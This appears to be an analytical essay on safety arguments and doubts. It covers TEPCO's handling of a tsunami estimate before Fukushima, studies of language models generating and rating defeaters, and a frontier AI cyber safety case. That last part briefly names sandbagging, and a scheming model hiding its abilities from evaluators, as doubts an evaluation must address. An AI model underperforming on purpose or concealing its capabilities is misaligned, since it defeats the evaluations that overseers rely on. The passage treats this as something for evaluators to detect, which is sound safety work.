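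On 10 June, TEPCO engineers explained the estimate to Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division. The water would reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, stand 5.7 metres deep there, and flood the buildings of reactors 1 to 4. To keep it out, TEPCO would need a wall about 10 metres high on top of the 10-metre ground, or about 3 metres high if it also built a breakwater offshore. The figure surprised Muto and the staff from other departments. One engineer told him that the headquarters had given no clear grounds for its view, but that the view could not be ruled out scientifically and TEPCO would not pass the review without it.

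Muto asked for more detail on the probabilities, the permits for a breakwater and ways to protect equipment. In July he decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the estimate before TEPCO committed to any works (The Asahi Shimbun, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022). In the meantime, TEPCO would use the society's existing method for the safety review.

### How credible the assessment was

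The doubt about the plant's design was clearly relevant, because a tsunami above 10 metres could cut off the power that cooled the reactors. The dispute was about whether the doubt was credible, and the sceptics had some good arguments.

Scientists did not fully understand how tsunami earthquakes happen. Some thought these earthquakes required loose sediment, which was prominent only in the trench off Sanriku, so a similar slip off Fukushima might not raise a large tsunami. The location of the 1611 earthquake was also uncertain, and one member of the headquarters' committee had suggested it struck much further north. The chairman called placing it off Sanriku a second-best solution, and worried that counting fewer earthquakes would weaken the warning. The High Court judges concluded that the wish to warn people had influenced parts of the assessment.

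Excluding the 1611 earthquake would leave two tsunami earthquakes in 400 years and reduce the estimated chance of another somewhere along the trench within 30 years only from 20 percent to 14 percent.

The lack of any recorded tsunami earthquake off Fukushima was also weak evidence of safety. A stretch of trench with a 6 percent chance of a tsunami earthquake in any 30-year period would go 400 years without one about 44 percent of the time.

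In 2003 the headquarters graded the reliability of its own forecasts from A to D. It gave this one an A for the earthquake's size but a C, "somewhat low", for both its location and its probability. The High Court counted the C grades against the assessment. But the headquarters had explained that the probability grade described how certain the figure was, not how soon the earthquake might come. If the 6 percent figure is unreliable, the true probability could be 2 percent or 12, so a low grade is a reason to find out more rather than to assume a smaller risk.

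Other public bodies hesitated too. The Cabinet Office's disaster staff doubted that anyone should invest heavily on such evidence, and got a warning about the limited data added to the preface. In 2006 a panel of the government's Central Disaster Management Council excluded tsunami earthquakes off Fukushima from its planning, although some members objected. The shareholders who later sued TEPCO's directors argued that the panel's decision was about budgets rather than science. If so, the decision should carry little weight for a nuclear plant, where flooding could do far more harm than on most of the coast.

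Two surveys show how divided seismologists were. In 2004, six seismologists gave, on average, 0.6 of their confidence to the view that a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench and 0.4 to the view that it could happen only where one had before. In 2008, eight seismologists chose among three views.

| View in the 2008 survey | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Only where tsunami earthquakes had happened before | 0.325 |
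| Anywhere, but with less slip in the south | 0.2875 |
| Anywhere, with as much slip in the south as in the north | 0.3875 |

The High Court thought these results too evenly split to support the 15.7-metre figure, which relied on the last view. That split is a fair reason to be unsure how high a wall the plant needed. But the last two views both allow for a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, and their combined weight of 0.675 is more useful for deciding whether the plant needed any protection from one.

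A tsunami in the year 869 provided separate evidence. Using one model of the earthquake that caused it, TEPCO calculated a height of less than 10 metres. Varying the assumptions would probably have added 20 or 30 percent, so any result above about 8.4 metres could have risen past 10 metres. But the model was still provisional, and TEPCO found no sediment from the 869 tsunami in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. The judges found no evidence that the directors knew, or could have known, about the likely increase.

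The credibility test requires only that a doubt be strong enough to investigate. Nobody at TEPCO claimed that the assessment was too weak for that, and Muto's referral was itself an investigation. People disagreed about whether the doubt was strong enough to act on before the investigation ended.

### How the study left the plant unchanged

TEPCO's plan was more definite than many postponements. TEPCO specified the evidence it would wait for, a revised version of the society's method, and set a target of about three years. A paper that TEPCO showed to other utilities even proposed taking feasible protective measures before the revision, because nobody could completely rule out the assessment. If TEPCO had taken such measures for the reactor buildings, further study would have been much easier to defend.

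The deadlines for the safety review were slipping as well. In June 2008 the engineers expected to submit the final report for Fukushima Daiichi in June 2009. By February 2009 the expected dates for its six reactors ranged from April 2010 to November 2012. At a meeting that month attended by the president, a department head mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible. Nobody asked him why they thought so. An official taking notes wrote "problem" and "can't release" beside the entry for tsunamis.

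Staff at another utility, Japan Atomic Power, asked one another whether such a delay was acceptable, but the company went along with TEPCO's plan. Between December 2008 and September 2009, it also added waterproof doors, shutters and flood barriers at its own plant, Tokai Daini, and raised an embankment using soil left over from other work. The embankment would not have kept out the tsunami calculated from the 1896 earthquake, and the High Court considered the waterproofing inadequate. Still, the company had made useful improvements within a year, based on the same disputed assessment.

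In March 2011 Fukushima Daiichi had no protection against a tsunami higher than 10 metres. All the alternating-current power equipment for reactors 1 to 4, and most of their direct-current equipment, was on the ground floor or in the basement of buildings with unsealed doors. According to TEPCO's timeline, the company was still explaining its tsunami work to the regulator that month. A second probability study, commissioned by TEPCO in late 2009, arrived at the end of March, after the accident.

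TEPCO could have estimated the risk of waiting. If the 6 percent figure was right, the chance of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima during a three-year study was about 0.6 percent. Not every such earthquake would have flooded the buildings, so the chance of disaster was lower. The company needed to compare that risk with the cost of temporary protection, but a plan that covered only the research did not require anyone to make that comparison.

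### Acting on a doubt that nobody can prove

A doubt that is too uncertain to prove can still justify a precaution if the possible loss is large enough. The Tokyo District Court later put TEPCO's loss from the accident at 13.3 trillion yen. The company's first probability study, finished in 2004, put the yearly chance of a 10-metre tsunami at reactor 4 at slightly less than 1 in 100,000. If every such tsunami caused the full loss, the expected loss was about 130 million yen a year, or 2.7 billion over 20 years. The study that arrived after the accident put the yearly chance at slightly under 1 in 10,000. On the same assumption, the expected loss was about 27 billion yen over 20 years.

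Nobody in 2008 had the 13.3 trillion figure, and the High Court found that methods for calculating these probabilities were not yet ready for practical use. Even so, the rough sums suggest that a few sealed doors, or a generator and batteries on higher ground, could have been worth buying even on the lower estimate, while a huge sea wall would have needed a stronger case.

The 2004 study also shows that the credibility dispute might have made little difference to the decision. The study gave equal weight to the two views of where tsunami earthquakes could happen, so giving all the weight to the headquarters' view could at most have doubled the result. The later study's result was about ten times higher, so most of the increase must have come from other changes to the model. Refining the model was worthwhile, but TEPCO did not have to settle the seismologists' argument before protecting its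 power supply.

People may also have been waiting to feel a sense of urgency. The judges found that neither TEPCO's engineers nor the academics and officials they consulted felt that a tsunami above 10 metres was imminent. A 6 percent chance in 30 years does not feel imminent to anyone, so an organisation that acts only when a danger feels imminent will neglect rare ones.

### What each court had to decide

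| Ruling | Legal question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Did directors break their duty of care to TEPCO by not promptly ordering tsunami protection? | Yes, and four had to pay damages |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Should the acquittals of two executives on charges of criminal negligence stand? | Yes |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Could directors foresee a tsunami above 10 metres clearly enough to have a duty to shut the plant down? | No |

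The two shareholder rulings are the easiest to compare because they concern the same lawsuit. *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company* (Johnston, 2022) reported that credibility was the central issue in the 2022 ruling. The District Court found that the 2002 assessment had considerable scientific reliability because leading researchers had compiled it. It called Muto's referral a "failure to take action", according to The Asahi Shimbun, and considered the delay extremely irrational. It also criticised the engineering society's method. *The TEPCO Shareholders' Lawsuit*, by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, explains that the court thought the people who devised the method had never considered whether there were tsunami sources off Fukushima.

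The District Court ordered four directors to pay the 13.3 trillion yen. It found that a fifth had also neglected his duty, but only from about July 2010, when an order from him would probably have come too late to prevent the accident.

The High Court reversed this after considering how strong the evidence had to be to require a particular action. The judges agreed that the directors did not need to foresee a tsunami as large as the real one, only one above 10 metres. But the judges reasoned that if the directors could foresee such a tsunami clearly enough to have a legal duty to act, they would have to shut the plant down rather than let the reactors run while builders worked on a wall.

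Shutting down Fukushima Daiichi would have been drastic because TEPCO would also have had to close the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, where the same calculation showed flooding. Together, the two plants generated about 23 percent of the electricity used in TEPCO's area. Fuel for replacement power cost between 6.9 and 11.2 yen per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 yen for nuclear fuel. The judges therefore wanted evidence strong enough to convince the people who would bear those costs, and found the assessment fell short.

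The weak point in the judges' reasoning is the step from acting on the risk to shutting down the plant. The shareholders argued that TEPCO could have made the buildings watertight in about two years. The judges replied that nobody had scientific evidence that the tsunami would not come before the work was finished. That is true, but nobody had evidence that it would not come before the engineering society finished its study either. A risk can be too high to leave alone for 30 years but still tolerable for the two years it takes to reduce it.

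The judges' stronger argument was factual. They found that before 2011 engineers mainly tried to keep water off a site, and would not have relied on doors alone against water several metres deep. A sea wall ordered in June 2008 could not realistically have been ready by March 2011. A different decision might therefore not have prevented the accident, but that does not show that the actual decision was a good one.

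IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* reports that Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, called the court's ruling "logically flawed". He argued that precise predictions of earthquakes and tsunamis are still impossible, so nobody could ever be liable under the court's standard. The shareholders planned to appeal. USALI's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* objects that the judges gave little weight to the directors' lack of urgency, although an earthquake had already shut down another nuclear plant.

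In the criminal case, court-appointed lawyers accused executives of negligence resulting in death and injury. The Supreme Court of Japan summarised the charges as claiming that the executives should have protected the plant from a tsunami above 10 metres. Newsday reports that dozens of elderly residents died after their forced evacuation. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the Supreme Court upheld the lower courts' view that the executives could not have predicted the accident. Maeda (2025), in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, a commentary on the decision, considers this the natural result of earlier Japanese cases on criminal negligence. He adds that the limits of punishment shift with social conditions and public attitudes, which is a good reason not to use them as an engineering standard.

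At the first criminal trial, in 2019, the court had also asked whether the assessment was reliable enough to justify stopping the reactors. CNIC points out that the court made no judgment about smaller measures. The 2019 and 2025 acquittals therefore don't settle what TEPCO should have done short of a shutdown, which is the question that matters most to a safety assessor.

The High Court judges wrote that directors should now face a stricter duty, and that a less specific warning should be enough to trigger it. They did not want future directors to treat their ruling as a model, and they urged nuclear operators to keep working to prevent severe accidents whether or not the law requires it.

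### What the accident can and cannot show

The calculated 15.7 metres was a less accurate prediction than the flooding of the site makes it seem. TEPCO had modelled a magnitude 8 earthquake, and the real one was magnitude 9. The model put the water directly in front of reactors 1 to 4 at only 9.3 metres, so engineers relying on it might have built too little protection there. In a separate case brought by evacuees, judges in Tokyo decided that the real tsunami was so different from the calculation that neither a sea wall nor watertight buildings would have prevented the accident (reported in Jiji Press' *福島第1原発事故、国の責任否定 津波予見できず*, 2021). A high court in Sendai had found the government liable a few months earlier, so judges disagreed about this evidence too.

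The Japan Society of Civil Engineers later acknowledged that its engineers and researchers had failed to estimate the scale of the earthquake and tsunami. The mistake was harder to see in 2008, when TEPCO's managers had a disputed forecast, an alarming calculation and several experts who thought that preparing for such a tsunami might be excessive. But one professor, whose advice stands out now because the tsunami came, told the company that it would need positive evidence to ignore the headquarters' view and suggested looking at recent tsunami protection at another plant.

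The earthquake might easily not have happened. Suppose 100 plants each face an independent 6 percent chance of such an earthquake in the next 30 years, and their managers all ignore the warning. On average, 94 plants would get through the 30 years without the earthquake, and their managers would seem sensible. Anyone investigating the other six would find a clear warning in the files, although all 100 managers had made the same decision on the same evidence.

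The headquarters' 2003 reliability grades would be a good place to look for warnings of earthquakes that did not happen, because they cover 18 forecast earthquakes and were made before anyone knew which would happen.

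## Doubts generated by language models and judged by people

Accident investigators start from the one doubt that turned out to matter. Researchers who ask a language model for doubts can see all of them, including the ones people set aside, so they can at least try to count how often people set aside a good one.

A language model is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes replies to prompts. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* was an early proposal to use such models to find defeaters. It argued that methods like eliminative argumentation cannot guarantee that engineers will think of every relevant doubt. A model can produce a page of doubts in seconds, but somebody then has to decide which ones deserve work.

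The main experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, two OpenAI models that much stronger ones have since replaced. Their success rates are therefore out of date, but the doubts are still difficult to judge.

### Four prompts at York University

In *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, Shahandashti (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on nine fragments of published assurance cases, eight from the CERN collider case and one from the air traffic control example about duplicate aircraft codes. The published fragments included 20 defeaters. Shahandashti removed them, gave the model the rest of each fragment and asked it to find defeaters.

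Every prompt explained the notation and told the model to think step by step. Two of the four also contained an example, the defeater "Unless the bulb is defective" for the claim that a light turns on. Two contained background information about the system.

Shahandashti then compared the model's answers with the original defeaters, using three formulas that score the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1. Two assessors with at least two years' experience with eliminative argumentation also rated how reasonable the new doubts were, from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

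| Prompt | Text match | Shared phrases (BLEU) | Shared vocabulary | Average rating (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example, no background | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 4.72 |
| One example, no background | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| No example, background | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| One example and background | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 3.89 |

The light bulb example made a surprisingly large difference, even though it has little to do with particle accelerators. Adding background information to a prompt that already had an example lowered the ratings, and Shahandashti suspects that the information was poorly structured. Even the best prompt was rated only "moderately reasonable".

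The same model had done much better when Shahandashti asked it 22 questions about the notation. Two researchers gave its answers an average of 1.40 on a scale where 1 meant totally correct, which the thesis compares to a grade of A. A model can evidently explain undercutting defeaters without being very good at finding them.

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) sorts the studies in this field into tests about notation, comparisons with material people had already written, and comparisons between models or prompts. The York thesis includes all three types. None of them establishes whether following up a generated doubt would have exposed a real problem.

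### A good doubt can score badly

Similarity to an existing list is a poor measure of a doubt's value, because the list contains only what one team thought of. In the air traffic control fragment, the list has two defeaters, about arriving aircraft and communications errors. If a model suggested that a controller might type the wrong code, that would be a sensible doubt, but it would lower the similarity score.

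The formulas also compare wording. The third, which the thesis calls semantic, scores two texts on the words they share and gives more weight to distinctive ones. "Power fails" and "loss of electricity" share no words, so they would score zero.

The list itself is flawed because it repeats, word for word, a doubt about an electromagnetic field outside its tolerance. Shahandashti observes that the model sometimes produced fewer doubts than the list contains and suggests finding a way to make it generate the right number, but the right number can't be taken from a list with a duplicate in it.

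Another listed defeater does little more than deny its claim. The claim is that a signal to remove the beam arrives in less than 100 microseconds, and the defeater is that the signal is too slow. A model could match this defeater by negating the claim and adding "unless", which is close to the "Unless it doesn't work" that Gohar and colleagues complained about.

Sixteen of the 20 defeaters rebut a claim, many by naming a part that might break, and only two attack an inference, so the test gives little evidence of whether the model can spot bad reasoning. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reports a related objection that Graydon raised in 2025. He found that researchers were redefining defeaters as hazards or failure conditions, which are different from flaws in an argument, so a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety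 analysis.

The assessors' ratings avoid some of these problems, since a person can recognise a good doubt that is missing from the list. The prompt with neither an example nor background information got the highest score for text match but by far the worst rating. Its answers may have echoed the claims without saying anything useful.

The definition of "reasonable" may also have contributed. It describes a doubt that "could reasonably be in the ground-truth but is not", where the ground truth is the original list. An assessor who took "but is not" literally would have to mark down any doubt that was already on the list.

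A single rating for reasonableness also combines the relevance and credibility tests. An assessor might give a 3 both to a doubt that would refute the claim but is very unlikely to be true, and to one that is probably true but hardly affects the claim. A team could look for evidence about the first and perhaps drop the second, but it can't tell from the rating which is which.

### "Strong" and "moderate" agreement

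The thesis reports strong agreement between the two assessors, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.89. *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, by Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, reports the same experiment with the same four average ratings, but calls the agreement moderate, based on a Cohen's kappa of 0.54.

Both can be right. Kendall's statistic measures whether two people put the doubts in the same order. Cohen's kappa measures how often they give exactly the same rating, after allowing for chance:

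κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose one assessor rates four doubts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a harsher one rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Kendall's statistic is 1 because they put the doubts in the same order, but kappa is about −0.23 because they never give a doubt the same rating.

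The relevant statistic depends on how the team uses the ratings. If the team investigates doubts from the top of the ranking until the money runs out, it needs only their order. If it discards every doubt rated 4 or worse, the ratings themselves matter, because the first assessor's ratings would eliminate one of the four doubts and the second's would eliminate two.

The paper also warns that GPT-4 Turbo may have seen the assurance cases before, because they were published in 2023 and the model's training data extends into that year. Shahandashti and colleagues had rewritten the fragments in a different format, which makes copying less likely, but some of the similarity could still come from memorization.

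### 171 doubts about a car and a collider

Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, showed generated doubts to the developers of the assurance cases. The 171 doubts concerned two systems, the CERN collider's protection system and a car's adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The developers confirmed 25 percent of the doubts, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument.

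In a talk also called *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) added that about 52 percent of the doubts were concrete about what was wrong, where, and why it mattered. Only about 5 percent were beyond repair, for example because they were incoherent or completely irrelevant.

These percentages measure different things. About 89 doubts were concrete and about 43 were confirmed, so at least 46 were concrete but unconfirmed. Viger makes the same point on a slide, calling informativeness necessary but not sufficient.

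The talk contrasts a useless doubt with a better one. The useless one is that there might be "an unconsidered factor somewhere in the ACC assurance case" (ACC is the cruise control). The better one is that the case doesn't consider whether the cruise control can cope with incorrect sensor inputs. This doubt also specifies the claim that the gap would undermine, and an engineer could start checking it right away. The talk uses both to illustrate what makes a doubt informative, and doesn't report that reviewers rejected one and accepted the other.

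The developers were well placed to recognise errors in their own cases, but they were also defending those cases. The confirmation bias that a model is meant to counter could also stop them from confirming the doubts it generates. CERN's experts had already disagreed with two of the three dismissals in the collider case, so some of the roughly 128 unconfirmed doubts may have more merit than they appeared to.

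Viger also reports a study in which eight practitioners used the method while developing assurance cases. They added about 32 percent of the generated doubts to their cases, and found the method especially useful as a check after making their own first attempt. This percentage is probably a more useful measure than similarity to a list, because the practitioners decided what to do with each doubt. But a doubt they left out could still be valid if their case already dealt with it.

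In the same study, about 23 percent of the doubts were found only by people and about 30 percent only by the model. If both figures are shares of the same total, the remaining 47 percent or so were found by both. That is a good reason to use both, and to let the engineers write down their own doubts before they see the model's.

Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless, because a false doubt makes engineers too cautious rather than too confident. That holds as long as they have time to consider every doubt properly. If reading and checking a doubt takes 15 minutes, 200 doubts take 50 hours, and a reviewer who has just rejected thirty in a row may not consider the next one carefully.

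### How much the reviewers disagreed

Rohlinger and colleagues studied how two human reviewers had rated the same generated doubts. (Viger's talk mentions three reviewers.) They count 75 doubts about the cruise control and 97 about the collider, which makes 172 rather than 171. GPT-4 had produced them from nine fragments of the two cases.

The reviewers gave each doubt three marks, for what was wrong, where it was and why it mattered. A 0 meant the information was missing or did not comply, a 1 meant it was generic, and a 2 meant it was specific and reasonable.

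One doubt about the cruise control was that the effectiveness of the car's radar and machine learning system in keeping a safe distance "is uncertain". It scored 1 for "what" because "uncertain" is vague, 0 for "where" because it named no claim, and 2 for "why" because nobody can predict how a system will fail without understanding how it works inside. One doubt about the collider was that the argument relied entirely on one monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses. It scored 2 for "what" and "where", but only 1 for "why".

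The collider doubt's higher total doesn't make it more important. CERN might have dealt with it years ago, while a car that keeps its distance using software nobody has analysed could be a serious problem. The marks are useful for showing how easily someone could start work on a doubt, but low marks are not a reason to discard one.

The reviewers often disagreed even about this. Their highest kappa was 0.44, for where the cruise control doubts applied. For the collider, the three kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.33. When marking why the cruise control doubts mattered, the reviewers agreed on 42 of the 75, or 56 percent. Because both gave mostly 2s, chance alone would have produced about 57 percent agreement, so kappa was −0.02.

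If a team relied on one reviewer's marks to decide which doubts to keep, whether it looked into a doubt could depend on who was on duty that day. A cautious team could instead keep any doubt that at least one reviewer wants to keep, and accept the extra work.

### Losing one important doubt in ten

The studies report more about which doubts people kept than about which they should have kept. In an invented example, a model generates 200 doubts about a drone, of which 10 matter, and reviewers keep 9 of those 10 and 38 of the other 190. A count of the 47 kept doubts would not show that 38 of them don't matter, or that the reviewers set aside one that does.

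| | Kept | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that matter | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Doubts that do not | 38 | 152 | 190 |
| Total | 47 | 153 | 200 |

The reviewers were right about 152 of the 153 doubts they discarded, or 99.3 percent, but their one mistake meant they missed a tenth of the important doubts. The 99.3 percent is so high mainly because only ten of the 200 doubts were important. Discarding all 200 unread would have been right 95 percent of the time.

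A real team doesn't have this table. It knows that it kept 47 doubts and discarded 153, and it learns by investigating the 47 that 9 of them mattered. To estimate how many of the discarded doubts mattered, it can investigate a random sample of them as thoroughly as the ones it kept. The sample has to be random because if reviewers pick the doubts they feel uneasy about, the team can't generalize the result to all 153. It also helps to mix in some of the kept doubts and hide the original decisions, so that the person checking doesn't simply go along with them.

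If the team samples 60 of the 153 discarded doubts, the chance that the sample includes the one important doubt is about 39 percent. If it does, the team would estimate that the discarded doubts include 153/60, or about 2.6, important ones. Adding the 9 it kept gives 11.6, so the team would conclude that it had lost about 22 percent of the important doubts, more than twice the true figure. If the sample misses the doubt, which is more likely, the team would estimate that it had lost none. One sample of this size gives only a rough estimate, and a company would do better to combine samples from several projects that filter their doubts in the same way.

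The team may have lost important doubts even if a sample of the pile contains none. If 5 percent of the doubts in a large pile mattered, the chance of drawing 60 in a row that did not would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6 percent. That is unlikely but possible, so a sample of 60 with no important doubts is still consistent with a rate of about 5 percent. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, as with the 2,000 missions that had no third sensor fault. To lower the limit to 1 percent, the team would need a sample of about 300 doubts, none of them important.

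The limit is slightly tighter for the drone, because the sample of 60 is a large part of the pile of 153. Even so, if the pile held five important doubts, the sample would miss all of them about 8 percent of the time. The team would then have kept 9 important doubts and lost 5, more than a third of the total, even though the sample had turned up none. For a pile this small, it may be simpler to check every doubt, or at least every doubt about something that could kill somebody.

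Sampling also works only if the second reviewer judges correctly. If that person shares the first reviewers' training and assumptions, finding no errors in the sample may only mean that they all made the same mistakes. Assessors can test for this by planting doubts already known to matter, perhaps reworded from incident reports on similar systems, and counting how many the reviewers discard.

Someone could try the sampling on real data now, since Viger says the team has published all its generated doubts along with its assessments. Engineers who did not help write the two cases could properly investigate 60 of the doubts that the developers did not confirm.

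### Using a model as the filter

Rohlinger and colleagues tested whether software could take over the rating. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each doubt into a list of numbers, and trained simple classifiers on those numbers to predict the human marks. Some classifiers also used the doubt's similarity to parts of the assurance case. The training set consisted mostly of doubts that the two reviewers had marked alike, and the test set of doubts they had marked differently.

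The main result is an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.84, which makes the classifier look much better than it is. Against either reviewer alone, it scored between 0.43 and 0.69, so the higher figure apparently counts a mark as correct if it matches at least one reviewer's. If one reviewer gave a 1 and the other a 2, either mark would count as correct.

The classifier also gave almost everything the top mark. For what was wrong and why it mattered, it gave a 2 in 169 of 184 cases (92 percent), while the reviewers gave a 2 in 55 and 68 percent of the same cases. A team that used this classifier to discard vague doubts would discard very few doubts, whether good or vague.

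Rohlinger and colleagues also report that the classifier agreed with each reviewer better than the reviewers agreed with each other, but the test set contained the doubts the reviewers disagreed about, so their own agreement was bound to be low. For why the cruise control doubts mattered, kappa was −0.50 between the reviewers, and −0.09 and 0.10 between the classifier and each of them. Giving every doubt a 2 would produce a kappa of zero with each reviewer, which is also higher than −0.50. The results therefore don't show that the classifier judges doubts well, and Rohlinger and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes misses important domain knowledge, such as risks that the case does not model.

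To score whether a doubt identified where it applied, they used a simpler rule that searched the text for a reference to a numbered part of the case. The rule gave a 0 to 32 of the 92 doubts, while the two reviewers gave a 0 to 12 and 4. A doubt that described its target in ordinary words scored 0. A doubt about something missing from the case might also score 0, because a missing claim has no number.

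A filter that rewards similarity to the case could have the same weakness. The keypad case covers markings, a design review and user logs. A doubt about whether the markings match the review would share many words with it, while the doubt the authors had left open, about a temporary nurse on a dark ward, would share very few.

A newer language model would probably read doubts far better than this classifier, but using the same model, or a closely related one, to generate the doubts could cause a different problem. Suppose a model generates 80 of 100 important doubts and then, used as a filter, keeps 72 of those 80. Its developers could report that the filter keeps 90 percent of important doubts, but they wouldn't know how it handles the other 20, which were not in the test because the model never generated them.

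Those 20 might come from the engineers instead. If the model missed them because it lacks information about, for example, how ice forms on sensors, it may also rate them as far-fetched when an engineer raises them. In Viger's study, about 23 percent of the doubts came only from people, and a filter with the same gaps in information as the generator would be most likely to discard these. A fair test of a filter would therefore include important doubts that only people had found, and report separately how many of those the filter kept. Until a filter has been tested this way, it would be safer to use it only to order the doubts for people to read, and to keep sampling from the bottom of the list.

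## A safety argument that an AI model cannot help with cyberattacks

A team that uses a filter only to rank its doubts still needs a rule for ranking them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes one and tries it on the argument that an AI model is too weak to help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. The paper follows Assurance 2.0 and uses invented figures in its main example.

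Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) had published the argument three months earlier, in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, as an outline for developers to fill in. It is an *inability argument*, meaning an argument that the model could not do the harm even if its developer removed every safeguard.

### How a test score becomes a claim about safety

The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide the risk into conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, and novel attacks.

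For conventional attacks, the developer lists scenarios that combine an attacker, a method and a target, and tests at least the easiest ones. In one scenario, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests this with *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model has to find a weakness in a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. If the model can't raise the non-expert's performance in these exercises to that of a cybersecurity apprentice, the developer concludes that it couldn't do so in a real attack either, and that it is unlikely to help with harder scenarios.

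Goemans and colleagues list eight defeaters. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly. A hostile government might have better training data than the evaluators, and so get better performance from the model. The model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Goemans and colleagues suggest answers to some of the eight, such as setting a cautious pass mark, and leave the rest to whoever writes a full safety case.

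The developer can't test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so it promises to watch for them after release and to take the model offline if one appears. Goemans and colleagues point out that this can't work for a model that anyone can download and copy.

### Seven days to notice an attack and withdraw the model

Barrett and colleagues expanded the part about novel attacks. Their imaginary developer claims that it could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to withdraw the model. The developer also claims that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection.

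The period in the historical claim starts when somebody detects the attack, while the developer's seven days include the time it takes to detect it. The historical figure therefore omits damage done before detection.

Two doubts apply to this part of the argument. The *detection doubt* is whether a novel attack would be noticed in time, since such attacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks. The *shutdown doubt* is whether managers would follow the shutdown procedure in an emergency. Managers under pressure to keep a system online have not followed it, so a successful rehearsal is poor evidence that they would.

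To estimate confidence in the seven-day claim, Barrett and colleagues assigned probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 percent to the three steps, given the evidence for each. They also assigned probabilities of 70 to 90 percent to four supporting assumptions, for example that the rehearsal was realistic. Multiplying all seven gives 17 percent. Adding up the seven doubts instead gives 150 percent, which would put confidence below zero, so they round it up to zero. To reach 95 percent confidence by either method, the developer would need about 99.3 percent confidence in each of the seven parts.

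Detecting an attack, revising the case and withdrawing the model each depend on the step before, so Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method would multiply the confidence in each step here too. Each step would probably still need very high confidence.

A high probability also doesn't show how much the evidence contributed. Barrett and colleagues recommend comparing the probability of a claim before and after seeing the evidence. If a developer was already 90 percent sure that its model was harmless and a month of testing raised this to 95 percent, most of the confidence came from what the developer believed at the start.

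### Fifty simulated experts

Barrett and colleagues had no panel of experts to estimate the probabilities, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each instance estimated a probability, read a summary of the other answers and could then change its estimate, for up to five rounds. This is called the Delphi method when human experts do it.

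Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, and report that its probabilities matched the outcomes better than those on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. They then asked it how likely each of the eight defeaters in the template was to be true. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62 and 73 percent. It gave 19 percent to the eighth, that a scheming model could hide its abilities even when evaluators trained it further to bring them out.

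Ten repetitions gave similar answers, so another team could reproduce the results. This doesn't show that they are accurate, because all 50 simulated experts had learned from the same data. Also, unlike a forecasting question, "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" has no deadline or definite answer. Some attacks surely do stay undisclosed, so it is hard to say what a 69 percent chance of this would mean.

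Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to remain involved for now. They also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners. Thirteen had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence, and only one had a positive view.

### How the ranking works

The team starts with any doubt that attacks a step in the reasoning, because it could bring down the whole argument. Next come the doubts that would force the widest changes if they proved true, since those changes could make other investigations pointless. Each remaining doubt gets a score:

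Score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the doubt is true. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted the doubt. Effort is a subjective rating between 0 and 1 of how hard the doubt is to resolve. The team chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and the example sets all three to 1.

| Doubt | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
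|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection takes too long | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers delay the shutdown | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The team would investigate the detection doubt first. Barrett and colleagues calculated the two impacts by subtracting rounded totals. Without the rounding, the impacts are about 0.07 and 0.02, and their order is the same.

### How much the order depends on guesses

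Swapping the two effort ratings changes the order, with the shutdown doubt scoring 1.13 and the detection doubt 1.04. A team could easily misjudge the ratings this way, because it often learns how hard a doubt is to resolve only by trying.

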